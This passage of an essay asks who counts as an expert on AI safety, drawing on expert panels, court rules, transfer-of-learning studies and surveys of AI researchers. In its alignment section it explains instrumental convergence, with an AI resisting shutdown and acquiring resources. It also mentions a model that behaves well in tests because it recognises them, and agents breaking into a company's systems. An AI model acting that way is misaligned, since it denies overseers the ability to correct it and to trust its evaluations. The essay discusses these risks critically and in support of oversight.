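Someone also has to decide what counts as a safety question. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, addressed this in *Science* as governments were turning to AI safety researchers for help. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce, while big AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. It argued that the field's technical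 agenda was inadequate, and that "only a sociotechnical approach", which studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it, could truly limit the dangers. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a summary of their argument by the research institute Data & Society, stresses companies' accountability and the values of the many groups that AI affects, and notes that safety engineers have long worked in this way.

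How people define safety affects whom they regard as an expert on it. If safety means keeping control of a superhuman system, alignment researchers seem the obvious experts. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the term should cover every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and that each effort should be judged on its merits. By that definition, a lawyer who has spent ten years on discrimination in hiring is also a safety expert.

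But a broader definition doesn't make anyone more reliable. The lawyer may know a great deal about how employers use software to reject applicants but nothing about whether a model would deceive its developers. Lazar and Nelson's "only" also seems too strong. An engineer who closes a route from a test environment to the internet has limited a danger by purely technical means, though somebody still has to make sure the next engineer doesn't reopen it.

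It is also unclear how the people affected should take part. Stanford Ethics in Society's account of a workshop that Lazar helped organise notes that community advocacy groups are missing from much work on AI safety and may have important knowledge, but it does not specify what their role should be. One participant, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, suggested that outsiders need to see much more of how companies develop a model before anyone can say where the public could usefully intervene.

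### Three difficulties

Critics may worry that a mixed panel dilutes knowledge. Suppose one of ten members knows that a model behaved well in its safety tests because it recognised them as tests. If the panel averages its members' opinions, the opinion that matters most counts for a tenth of the total.

This is a good objection to averaging, but panels can work differently. They can give each question to the members who know about it, or make members explain their reasons before anyone votes. Neither method helps if nobody on the panel knows about the problem, which can easily happen when the evidence is inside a company. That is one argument for placing outside evaluators in AI companies.

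Another worry, which Weinberg took seriously, is that the public may be badly informed. He observed that each unlikely reactor failure seemed more plausible once people had discussed it in public, so American engineers added one safety system after another. He also recalled Immanuel Velikovsky, whose 1950 book *Worlds in Collision* scientists rejected as worthless. Many laypeople saw him as the victim of an arrogant elite and came close to demanding a vote on whether he was right.

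Yet Weinberg thought that public pressure had made American reactors safer. The Soviet public had no comparable right to take part in the debate, and until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised-water reactors had no containment shells, the heavy structures that keep radioactive material in after an accident. Soviet engineers said that the kind of accident these shells are built for was not credible. Weinberg was cautious about how much of the difference came from public debate, because the United States also had an influential committee on reactor safety. Fourteen years after he wrote, a Soviet reactor of another design, also without a full containment structure, exploded at Chernobyl.

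His cases suggest that the public is most useful in deciding how much safety it wants and least useful in judging a scientific theory. But people can't sensibly decide how much risk to accept if they are badly wrong about how large the risk is. Someone who thinks chatbots are already conscious and plotting will want different rules from someone who thinks they are a fad. Dividing authority therefore works only if the public hears from experts it has some reason to trust, but Hinton and LeCun have been giving it opposite advice.

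The hardest difficulty is that someone must still put the parts together. Suppose that AI researchers see a 50% chance that within ten years an AI will be able to design a dangerous new virus. Call this event A. Specialists in biological weapons see a 2% chance that somebody will then make such a virus and release it, which is event B. The probability of both is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

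which gives 1%. The second number has to be the chance of a release in a world where such an AI exists. If the weapons specialists were thinking of attackers with today's skills, they may have overlooked that the same AI could guide a beginner through the laboratory work. With that in mind they might say 20%, and the answer would be 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two groups can each answer competently and still produce a total that is wrong by a factor of ten.

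Somebody has to understand both fields well enough to catch the mistake by asking each group what it was assuming. Someone with Collins's kind of fluency in both could do it, but such people are rare. Whoever combines the two groups' work also has a good deal of influence over the result, so dividing authority still leaves the problem of whether to trust that person.

### How official panels choose their members

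Governments have already had to choose people for this work. The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to advise the office that enforces its rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 68, the European Commission picks members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, and they must be independent of any company that provides AI systems. This rules out an employee of OpenAI but not a university researcher who trains neural networks. If panel members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a formal alert.

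Article 67 creates a separate advisory forum with seats for industry, small firms, universities and civil society. The Act thus separates the scientific panel's technical advice from that of interested parties, much as Collins and Evans would want, though neither body gives ordinary citizens a seat. The panel's focus on AI expertise is a sensible way to find people who can tell whether a model is dangerous, but it works poorly for finding people who understand unemployment.

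In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The selection criteria include expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, which stops a few American companies from filling the panel. The members summarise the evidence in reports that are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so governments still make the decisions.

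The International AI Safety Report follows the same rule. Bengio chairs it, and some 30 countries and several international bodies nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. Computer scientists, including Hinton and Stuart Russell, were the largest group of senior advisers, but the economist Daron Acemoglu, the safety engineer John McDermid and Alondra Nelson herself also served. Bengio's strong opinions on the dispute matter because he leads the work of combining everyone's contributions, but readers who distrust him can check whether the cited evidence supports the text.

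*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that recruited 272 people from 37 countries and divided questions among them. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and then answer again. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI research lab or a safety organisation, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Skill at making models faster was not enough to qualify. Of the 227 participants whose employers the study lists, 102 worked at universities and only nine (4%) at companies developing the most advanced AI.

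Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious harm. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimate for that risk fell to 12%.

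Saeri and colleagues let people judge the size of a risk only if they said they knew about it. This closely follows the principle of dividing authority, but the experts certified themselves generously. On average, each claimed to know about more than eight of the 24 risks. That is a lot when the list runs from cyberattacks to employment and the environment, even though one person may well understand related risks such as transparency and robustness.

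The method also makes the risks hard to compare. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, and they put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 12%, even with precautions. The 125 people who said they knew about AI pursuing its own goals put that risk at 9%. Because different people gave the two estimates, they don't show that environmental harm is the more likely cause of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to specialise in risks that worry them. They also warn that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than others.

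The results are more useful on responsibility. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and AI developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation and medicines, where the public also depends on manufacturers and regulators, but strict standards and the threat of lawsuits give manufacturers reason to be careful. The company in the invented release decision above had no such reason, so it counted $90 million of a possible $1,990 million in harm.

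They also separate the experts' disagreements about who is exposed to a risk from those about who is responsible. The first kind are mostly factual and could be settled by better evidence, while the second are mostly about values. For example, whether a company that rents out computers should answer for what its customers' AI agents do depends on how far along the supply chain people think blame should extend. The panel's 272 experts have no special authority on that question, and adding more experts would not change this.

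### Expert witnesses

Courts have had to decide for centuries when a specialist may speak. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets people testify as experts if they are qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls an expert must also show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute.
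- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

A court can exclude an expert's opinion even if the expert is qualified. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a family sued after a tyre blew out and a passenger died. Their expert, a mechanical engineer who had worked for Michelin for ten years, said a defect had caused the blowout. The trial judge accepted that he was qualified but excluded his testimony because his method for telling a defective tyre from a misused one wasn't reliable enough. The Supreme Court upheld the decision. An AI researcher who gave a court a probability of extinction would also have to show that the method behind it was reliable, even if the researcher had built many AI models.

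Satta thinks that expert witnesses must not trespass into other fields, even with a disclaimer. In his view, judges should refuse to admit witnesses who are recognisably outside their field, lawyers should expose them in cross-examination, and jurors should give their testimony less weight. He thinks that credentials and track records are often enough to show who is trespassing. That seems right for a chemist who testifies about medicine. Trespassing is harder to identify in AI, where no licence separates one specialty from another and a doctorate in machine learning may or may not have involved any work on safety.

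Stuart Russell's testimony in a 2026 lawsuit shows how an expert's knowledge can leave the main question open. Elon Musk accused his co-founder Sam Altman of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. According to ABC News, the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers. Russell was the only expert witness Musk called to speak directly about the technology. He told the jury that AI development carries risks such as cyberattacks and misalignment, as eWeek reports in *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*. He could explain why competition between AI companies might be dangerous, but his testimony couldn't by itself show that OpenAI had broken a promise, because that depended on what the founders had said and written to one another.

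## Does skill in one field carry over to another?

People who trust AI researchers on questions outside AI often assume that someone who has learned to reason carefully about one subject will do so about others. Ballantyne thinks experts seldom have good grounds for assuming this about themselves. Whether skill carries over also matters to people who would treat different experts as authorities on different questions, because it affects how much someone who builds AI can usefully add to a discussion of jobs or accidents.

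Psychologists have argued for over a century about "transfer", the use of old learning on new problems. Detterman (1993) doubts that people do it regularly, and remarks that universities are full of professors trying to make one significant transfer. Other researchers think transfer is everywhere if one knows where to look, according to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*.

### What people transfer, and how far

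Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci thought the argument had stalled because psychologists were comparing very different cases of transfer. In *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), they listed nine ways such cases can differ.

Three of these nine factors concern what a person transfers: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether it makes the person faster, more accurate, or likelier to choose a good approach; and whether the person has to remember it unprompted or only carry it out when asked. The other six concern how the new setting compares with the old one: its subject, place and purpose, how much time has passed, whether people work alone or together, and whether they write, talk or use their hands. Transfer is "near" if the settings are alike in most of these respects and "far" if they aren't.

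Suppose an engineer learns to check whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data. Running the same check on another model a week later is near transfer. Years later, a ministry asks her whether a trial of AI tutors in schools was fair. The principle is much the same, since leaked exam questions would spoil the trial too. But the subject, place and purpose have changed, and nobody reminds her to look for leaks.

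Barnett and Ceci concluded that it makes no sense to look for a single measure of how well people manage far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but many of the conditions that matter most were still untested.

### A target under water

One of the clearest examples of learning carrying over comes from an experiment that Judd published in 1908 and Hendrickson and Schroeder repeated in 1941. In the later version, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at a small target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aimed where the target seemed to be would almost certainly miss.

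The experimenters divided the boys at random. They explained the bending of light to one group and told the other only to try to hit the target. When they then changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it.

The two experiments agree, which is good evidence that knowing a principle can help with a similar task. But the new task was very similar to the old one, since the boys had the same guns and the same purpose, and little time had passed. As Ballantyne notes, they would have had no reason to trust their adjustment in a liquid with different properties.

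Small changes in a problem or its setting can keep people from applying a skill they already have. Ballantyne describes children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street but couldn't solve similar ones with pencil and paper at school. In an experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure.

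People can also transfer a skill to a problem it doesn't fit. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters of the children gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that this was what you do in such problems. An AI researcher who expects unemployment to rise as steadily as AI models' test scores might be making a subtler version of this mistake.

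### Chemists and Soviet farms

*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes the results of a study of experts by Voss and colleagues (1983). Participants had to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to say how they would increase production. Some were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, and others were political scientists who specialised in other places, such as Latin America. The rest were undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy and chemistry professors.

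Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few general solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates skipped most of that work and proposed many specific fixes, and the chemists did no better than the undergraduates. Only the Soviet specialists backed their solutions with long chains of argument.

This result counts against the idea that scientific training prepares people to advise on public policy. But the undergraduates were studying Soviet policy and the chemists presumably weren't, so general skill may have made up for some of what the chemists didn't know. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. The study also measured how people argued, and nobody could check whether the specialists' plans would have produced more grain.

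Schraagen (1993) used a similar design, asking people to plan a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola compared with Pepsi and another brand. Psychologists from other specialties planned their studies as systematically as experts on taste did, and much more systematically than students. But the experts on taste rated the outsiders' plans well below those of their own colleagues. The outsiders' plans were logical, but many were unlikely to work for practical reasons.

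Schunn and Anderson then ran their own experiment, asking four memory researchers, six psychologists from other specialties and 30 undergraduates to find out why people remember things better when they space out their study. Participants designed experiments on a computer, saw simulated results, and could try again. Both groups of psychologists had many general skills that the undergraduates lacked. The groups were small, and the experts all came from one discipline, psychology.

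Historians show a similar pattern. Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school seniors conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. Historians of other countries did worse than specialists in American history, but they did better than the students because they asked who had written each document and why. These studies suggest that experts can apply a good deal of their skill in a neighbouring specialty, though the chemists were working much further from their own field.

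### What graduate school teaches

Training in a narrow field might still improve how people reason about everyday life. To find out, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, 1988) tested first-year graduate students at the University of Michigan and retested some of them two years later. The second round included 87 students in medicine, 77 in law, 24 in psychology and 18 in chemistry.

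One question was about why baseball's leading batter is often getting a hit in about 45% of his attempts two weeks into a season, when nobody has ever finished a season with such a high average. The best explanation is that the early figure may be a fluke. In another question, a mayor boasts that crime has fallen by 12% since he appointed a police chief. The evidence that most damages his claim is that crime fell by 18% in two similar cities nearby.

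Psychology students improved dramatically on questions like these and medical students improved substantially, but law and chemistry students showed no significant improvement. On problems about rules, such as deciding which passengers' forms an airport official must check to enforce a vaccination requirement, law, medical and psychology students all improved, but chemistry students again did not.

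Lehman and colleagues explain this by what each subject teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with chance and with causes that are hard to separate. Lawyers practise reasoning about permissions and obligations. Chemists in their first years of graduate school have "the luxury of not being confronted with messy problems" and learn little statistics.

Many chemistry students had dropped out, so the team partly repeated the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, where fewer dropped out. This time they compared first-year and third-year students. In the social branches of psychology, third-years got 64% of the questions about statistics and evidence right, while first-years got about 40%. In chemistry, third-years got 34% and first-years 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

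The UCLA psychology students who worked on subjects closer to natural science, such as physiology, didn't improve either. They had learned statistics too, but Lehman and colleagues think they had less practice applying it to ordinary events. That would be an important qualification, but it rests on 17 students at one university.

The benefits may also be narrower, because many of the questions were about how people behave. Psychology students may have done well because they knew the usual alternative explanations for behaviour, not because they had learned a general way of thinking. Other psychologists have found that ordinary education, even at graduate level, has very little effect on informal reasoning, such as building a case in an essay.

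Later work on statistical training gives mixed support. Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones. The trained participants gave more analytical answers to everyday problems, but the training eliminated bias only in their written justifications. An AI researcher might correctly explain why a small survey proves little and still let a striking story about one company shape her forecast.

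### Feeling like an expert

Patchy transfer would be less of a problem if AI researchers could tell when their skills no longer applied. Kruger and Dunning argued in 1999 that people who know little about a subject often lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes. For this reason, Ballantyne expects many trespassers (experts who judge questions outside their field) to be unaware of their limits.

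In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested whether people who feel knowledgeable claim to know things that don't exist. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes one experiment in which 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance and of 15 financial terms. The researchers had made up three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks".

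People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to say they knew made-up financial terms, whatever their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were fictitious didn't weaken the link, which suggests that they weren't just trying to look clever. In another experiment, some people took an easy geography quiz and others took a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more expert and were more likely to say they had heard of places that don't exist.

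Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in Germany. In *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, they asked 168 students how confident they were of solving some mathematical problems and how familiar they were with a list of concepts, some of them invented. The more confident students claimed more familiarity with the invented concepts. The study measured confidence in solving problems rather than a general sense of expertise, so it didn't replicate the American experiments.

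Atir and her colleagues found that people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed about biology in particular. The evidence doesn't show that expertise in AI leads researchers to overestimate their knowledge of economics. An AI researcher who considers herself ignorant of economics may be at little risk of overclaiming about it. The geography quiz suggests that her risk would be higher if she had read a popular book on the labour market and found it easy.

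In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge* (2024), the same three psychologists report that true experts overclaim less, while people who merely see themselves as experts overclaim more. The people most likely to overclaim are therefore those who think they know a field well but don't.

Even experts don't always notice when they are wrong. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, quizzed experts and non-experts on climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game*, this was because they got more answers right and were rightly sure of them. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong. So a senator can't use an AI researcher's tone to identify mistakes in the testimony, even when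 the researcher keeps to his own field. The quizzes didn't measure how well experts predict events, which Philip Tetlock studied directly.

### What AI researchers can take with them

None of these experiments tested AI researchers, and most are older than modern machine learning, so one can only compare what the field of AI teaches with what seems to have helped other people.

By that comparison, machine learning is more like psychology than chemistry. Chance affects its results, so a careful researcher trains a model several times from different random starting points before believing that a new method works. She also removes one component at a time to see which made the difference. If a system that diagnoses lung disease does suspiciously well, she checks whether it has learned to recognise the scanner at the hospital with the sickest patients. These habits should help her doubt the mayor's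 boast about crime, or a report that companies using AI grow faster, since companies that were already growing may be better able to afford AI.

She is less certain to think of using them. A researcher who applies statistics only to models may resemble the UCLA psychologists who didn't improve. Some AI researchers also do work that involves very little statistics, such as making code run faster on a chip.

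Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, probably transfers as well. A professional tester might read a draft law that covers only models above a certain size and notice that a company could avoid it by building one just below the limit. But to judge whether any company would do this, she would also need to know about inspectors, fines and company lawyers.

AI researchers have to get that kind of knowledge from outside machine learning, which doesn't teach which agency may issue a rule, how long it will take, or how laid-off workers find new jobs. Lacking it can ruin a study whose design is sound, as with Schraagen's outsiders. For example, if an AI researcher tests a tutoring program by giving it to half the pupils in each class, a teacher could warn her that those pupils will soon share it with the other half.

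Investigating accidents requires different knowledge and habits from AI research. When a model fails a test, its developers can often rerun the test many times, but a crash investigator has only one wreck and witnesses whose memories may change. She has to know what evidence to preserve before anyone moves it and how to question a frightened operator. An AI researcher could learn these skills, but is unlikely to have learned them from training models.

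Forecasting human extinction is further from the daily work of building AI than any of these tasks. Statistical training should make a researcher wary of any precise figure, but it can't make up for the lack of past cases to base a forecast on.

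## What AI researchers know of the fields that study safety and society

AI researchers can learn what their training leaves out, and some have. Most of the relevant knowledge is in alignment research, safety engineering and social science. People in each of these fields claim to understand AI's dangers or its effects better than someone who only builds models.

Graduate schools haven't always taught future AI researchers about law, philosophy and the social study of technology. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) noted in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that computer science departments had begun to draw on these fields, but mostly in undergraduate courses. Graduate students, who do much of the research and may later make decisions at companies, could miss them altogether. Andrus and colleagues wanted these students to work on real public problems as part of their training.

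### Off switches and worst cases

Instrumental convergence is one idea that alignment researchers know and many builders don't. Suppose a company tells an AI system to ship as many parcels as it can from a warehouse. The system can't ship anything after somebody switches it off, so if it plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death or want power. Money and extra computing power would also help it ship parcels. The same reasoning applies to a system trying to cure malaria or win at chess.

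An engineer who checks only whether the goal is harmless will miss this. But the argument doesn't show that real systems will resist shutdown, because it assumes a system that makes long plans and pursues only its goal. Developers may be able to train systems to accept correction, a property alignment researchers call "corrigibility".

Alignment researchers also need a different kind of evidence than most AI researchers do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that in most of AI a success rate of 99.9% would count as excellent. But at that rate, a chatbot that answers ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day, and one of those failures might be usable instructions for a pathogen. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses this figure only as an analogy, because nobody has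 the data to calculate such a rate for AI.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers know that a machine can fail even when all its parts work. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has written about the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs jolted their sensors as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and that the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. In that case, the legs, the sensors and the software each did what their specifications required.

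Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this way of thinking to AI. They draw six lessons from past disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, rush, hide bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and leave operators to take the blame.

Boeing's 737 MAX 8 illustrates the second and fifth of these failings. When Boeing added a subsystem to the aircraft, it told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX 8, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. Two of the aircraft crashed. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it relied on a model's good record as a chatbot when giving that model control of a hospital's computers.

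Safety engineers also know why it is risky to rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed. But psychologists have known since at least the 1980s that people tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that nearly always works. A developer who proposes that a nurse check a medical chatbot's advice may see the nurse as a safeguard, but Kroll and colleagues expect her to get the blame when she misses an error.

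An AI researcher could learn all this in a few weeks. Learning how a particular hospital or airline works would be harder, and safety engineers usually do that by visiting.

### Where the software stops

Social scientists study what happens after people start using a system. In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues described five "abstraction traps", mistakes that technical researchers make when they simplify a social problem to solve it. One, the "framing trap", is leaving out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair.

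Suppose a court buys software that predicts which defendants won't turn up for trial. The developers test it on two ethnic groups. It flags 30 of every 100 defendants in each group as high-risk and is equally accurate for both, so the developers call it fair. The judges then lock up everyone it flags in the first group but overrule half of its warnings about the second, so the court detains 30 in 100 defendants from the first group and 15 in 100 from the second. The developers wouldn't discover this by testing only the software, because the unfairness comes from the judges.

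This example is invented, but Kroll and colleagues describe a real case in which developers who were worried about bias still missed it. The developers built a model to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used the cost of each patient's treatment to measure how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were.

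The statistics in this case aren't difficult, but the developers also needed to know who gets medical care in America and who goes without. A health economist or a doctor in a poor neighbourhood could have told them. Technical researchers can learn to ask such questions, and two of Selbst's four co-authors were computer scientists.

### What Field's respondents knew

Field surveyed AI researchers about their knowledge of alignment. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and 111 (about 10%) replied.

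He reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages fit a sample of 86, not 111, so probably about eight were safety researchers. Most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

Respondents said how well they knew four ideas from alignment research. "Scalable oversight" refers to ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The middle column below shows what remains after subtracting the figures Field gives.

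| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew a little | Knew a fair amount, or knew it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Of the experts, 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. Field's summary mistakenly says that only 21% "had heard of" it. Some of the remaining 63% had heard the term too, but Field's table combines them with those who had never heard of it.

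Researchers can know an idea without knowing its name. Field also asked about empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Much of machine learning works this way, yet 43% of respondents had at most heard of the term, and many of them presumably use the method every week. Similarly, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence".

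Some of the ignorance is probably real, though, since 35% of respondents agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Anyone who had thought through the warehouse example would at least hesitate to agree that this is always possible.

Respondents who knew least about alignment were the least worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that others overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

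Field suggests that some researchers may doubt the danger because they haven't read about it. That may be true, but worried people are also more likely to read about alignment, so the link between familiarity and worry is not by itself evidence that the danger is real. The few safety researchers also make the link look stronger, since they knew the terms and nearly all rejected the idea that an off switch is enough.

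In a small experiment, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three were warnings about powerful technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects.

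This counts a little against the idea that researchers would worry if they knew the arguments. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and none read for more than a few minutes. A better test would follow researchers through a course on alignment that they hadn't chosen to take.

Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than other respondents about machine learning, especially specialised topics such as Markov random fields, which represent the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. There were only about eight safety researchers, most from the same fellowship, so this is weak evidence about alignment researchers in general. Still, people who worry about future AI systems don't necessarily know more about current ones.

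Researchers who knew little about alignment weren't necessarily hostile to it. Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time and slows progress. But people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Field also ran the survey before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and researchers have probably talked about self-preservation and control much more since.

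### What researchers have written about society

To get AI researchers to think about the effects of their work, NeurIPS required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering both good and bad consequences. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

The average statement was 169 words long. In about 10% of papers, the statement was in effect an opt-out, such as "not applicable". The figure was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications. The organisers had said that very theoretical papers could opt out.

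Specialists also differed in how much they wrote. Statements in papers on language averaged 223 words, compared with 166 in papers on computer vision. The language average excludes the 4,337-word statement in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. That statement suggests that people who build a powerful system can think at length about its effects when they want to.

Broader impact statements used words such as "positive" more often than words such as "negative" (4.6 times on average, compared with 3.6). This measure is crude, because a sentence saying a system will have no positive effect would count as positive. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely and found that some mentioned only benefits. Others went into detail, including one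 that discussed parole decisions.

Many statements named a technical effect without saying how it would affect people. For instance, a researcher might write that a method makes systems more robust. The reader has to work out that this could prevent self-driving cars from crashing or make a surveillance system harder to evade.

These statements don't show everything the researchers knew. The conference told them that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement but might reject papers on ethical grounds, so someone who had thought of an alarming use for their own method had good reason to leave it out. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statements and some of whom called the task a "burden". In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which researchers indicated whether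 their paper discussed possible harm to society.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied 100 of the most cited machine-learning papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 and recorded the values that researchers appealed to, unprompted, to justify their work. The most common value was performance, which appeared in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Efficiency, novelty and how well a method generalises to new data were also common. Only 15% of the papers connected their work to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

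A paper about a faster training method may not need to mention society, but *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues that even technical values such as accuracy aren't politically neutral. If 5% of a hospital's patients belong to a minority, a model could misdiagnose every one of them and still be 95% accurate. A researcher who reports only overall accuracy has in effect decided, perhaps without noticing, that it doesn't matter which patients the model misdiagnoses.

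Both sets of papers date from before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers think now. When O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers in 2024, nearly all who answered could name something about AI that worried them. Later evidence about published research is more limited. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the search for values to many more papers, but only to their abstracts, where few people would discuss side effects.

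Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give a rough idea of how much recent AI research deals with safety or ethics. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences and used keywords and a language model to identify those on either subject. They found 6,442, or about 6%, even though three of the conferences specialise in such work. However, researchers can know about a subject without publishing on it.

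### Weaknesses of alignment research

Governments could consult alignment researchers instead of builders, who often know little about alignment, but these researchers have blind spots too. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues criticised AI safety as a closed community. Kroll and colleagues quote their complaint that the field has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignores work from outside its own disciplines and ideology. Bo and colleagues mention similar criticisms of its ties to effective altruism, but add that the field has since broadened to include governance and the safety of whole systems.

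A closed community could help explain Field's correlation. Someone who joins a reading group on alignment may pick up the term "instrumental convergence" and the fear of extinction from the same people. The fear could still be justified, but Goldman's warning about counting a guru's followers would apply.

A small pilot study by Navaie suggests that alignment researchers also rarely check one another's results. None of the ten papers he examined cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations. Four reported how a system behaved in the worst case or under deliberate attack, and all four were about that kind of testing.

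A sample of ten papers is so small that it could include no independent checks even if more than a quarter of the field's papers had them. Navaie also judged the papers alone and is promoting a code of practice that would require such checks. He plans a larger study in which a second person also judges the papers. Until then, his result is a reason to ask an alignment researcher who else has tested a claim.

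Another question is what alignment researchers mean by human values. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) observe in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that much of the field tries to have systems learn people's preferences by watching what they do. Designers then don't have to decide which values matter. But a system that watched the judges in the invented court would learn to treat the two groups differently, and somebody would still have to say that this was wrong.

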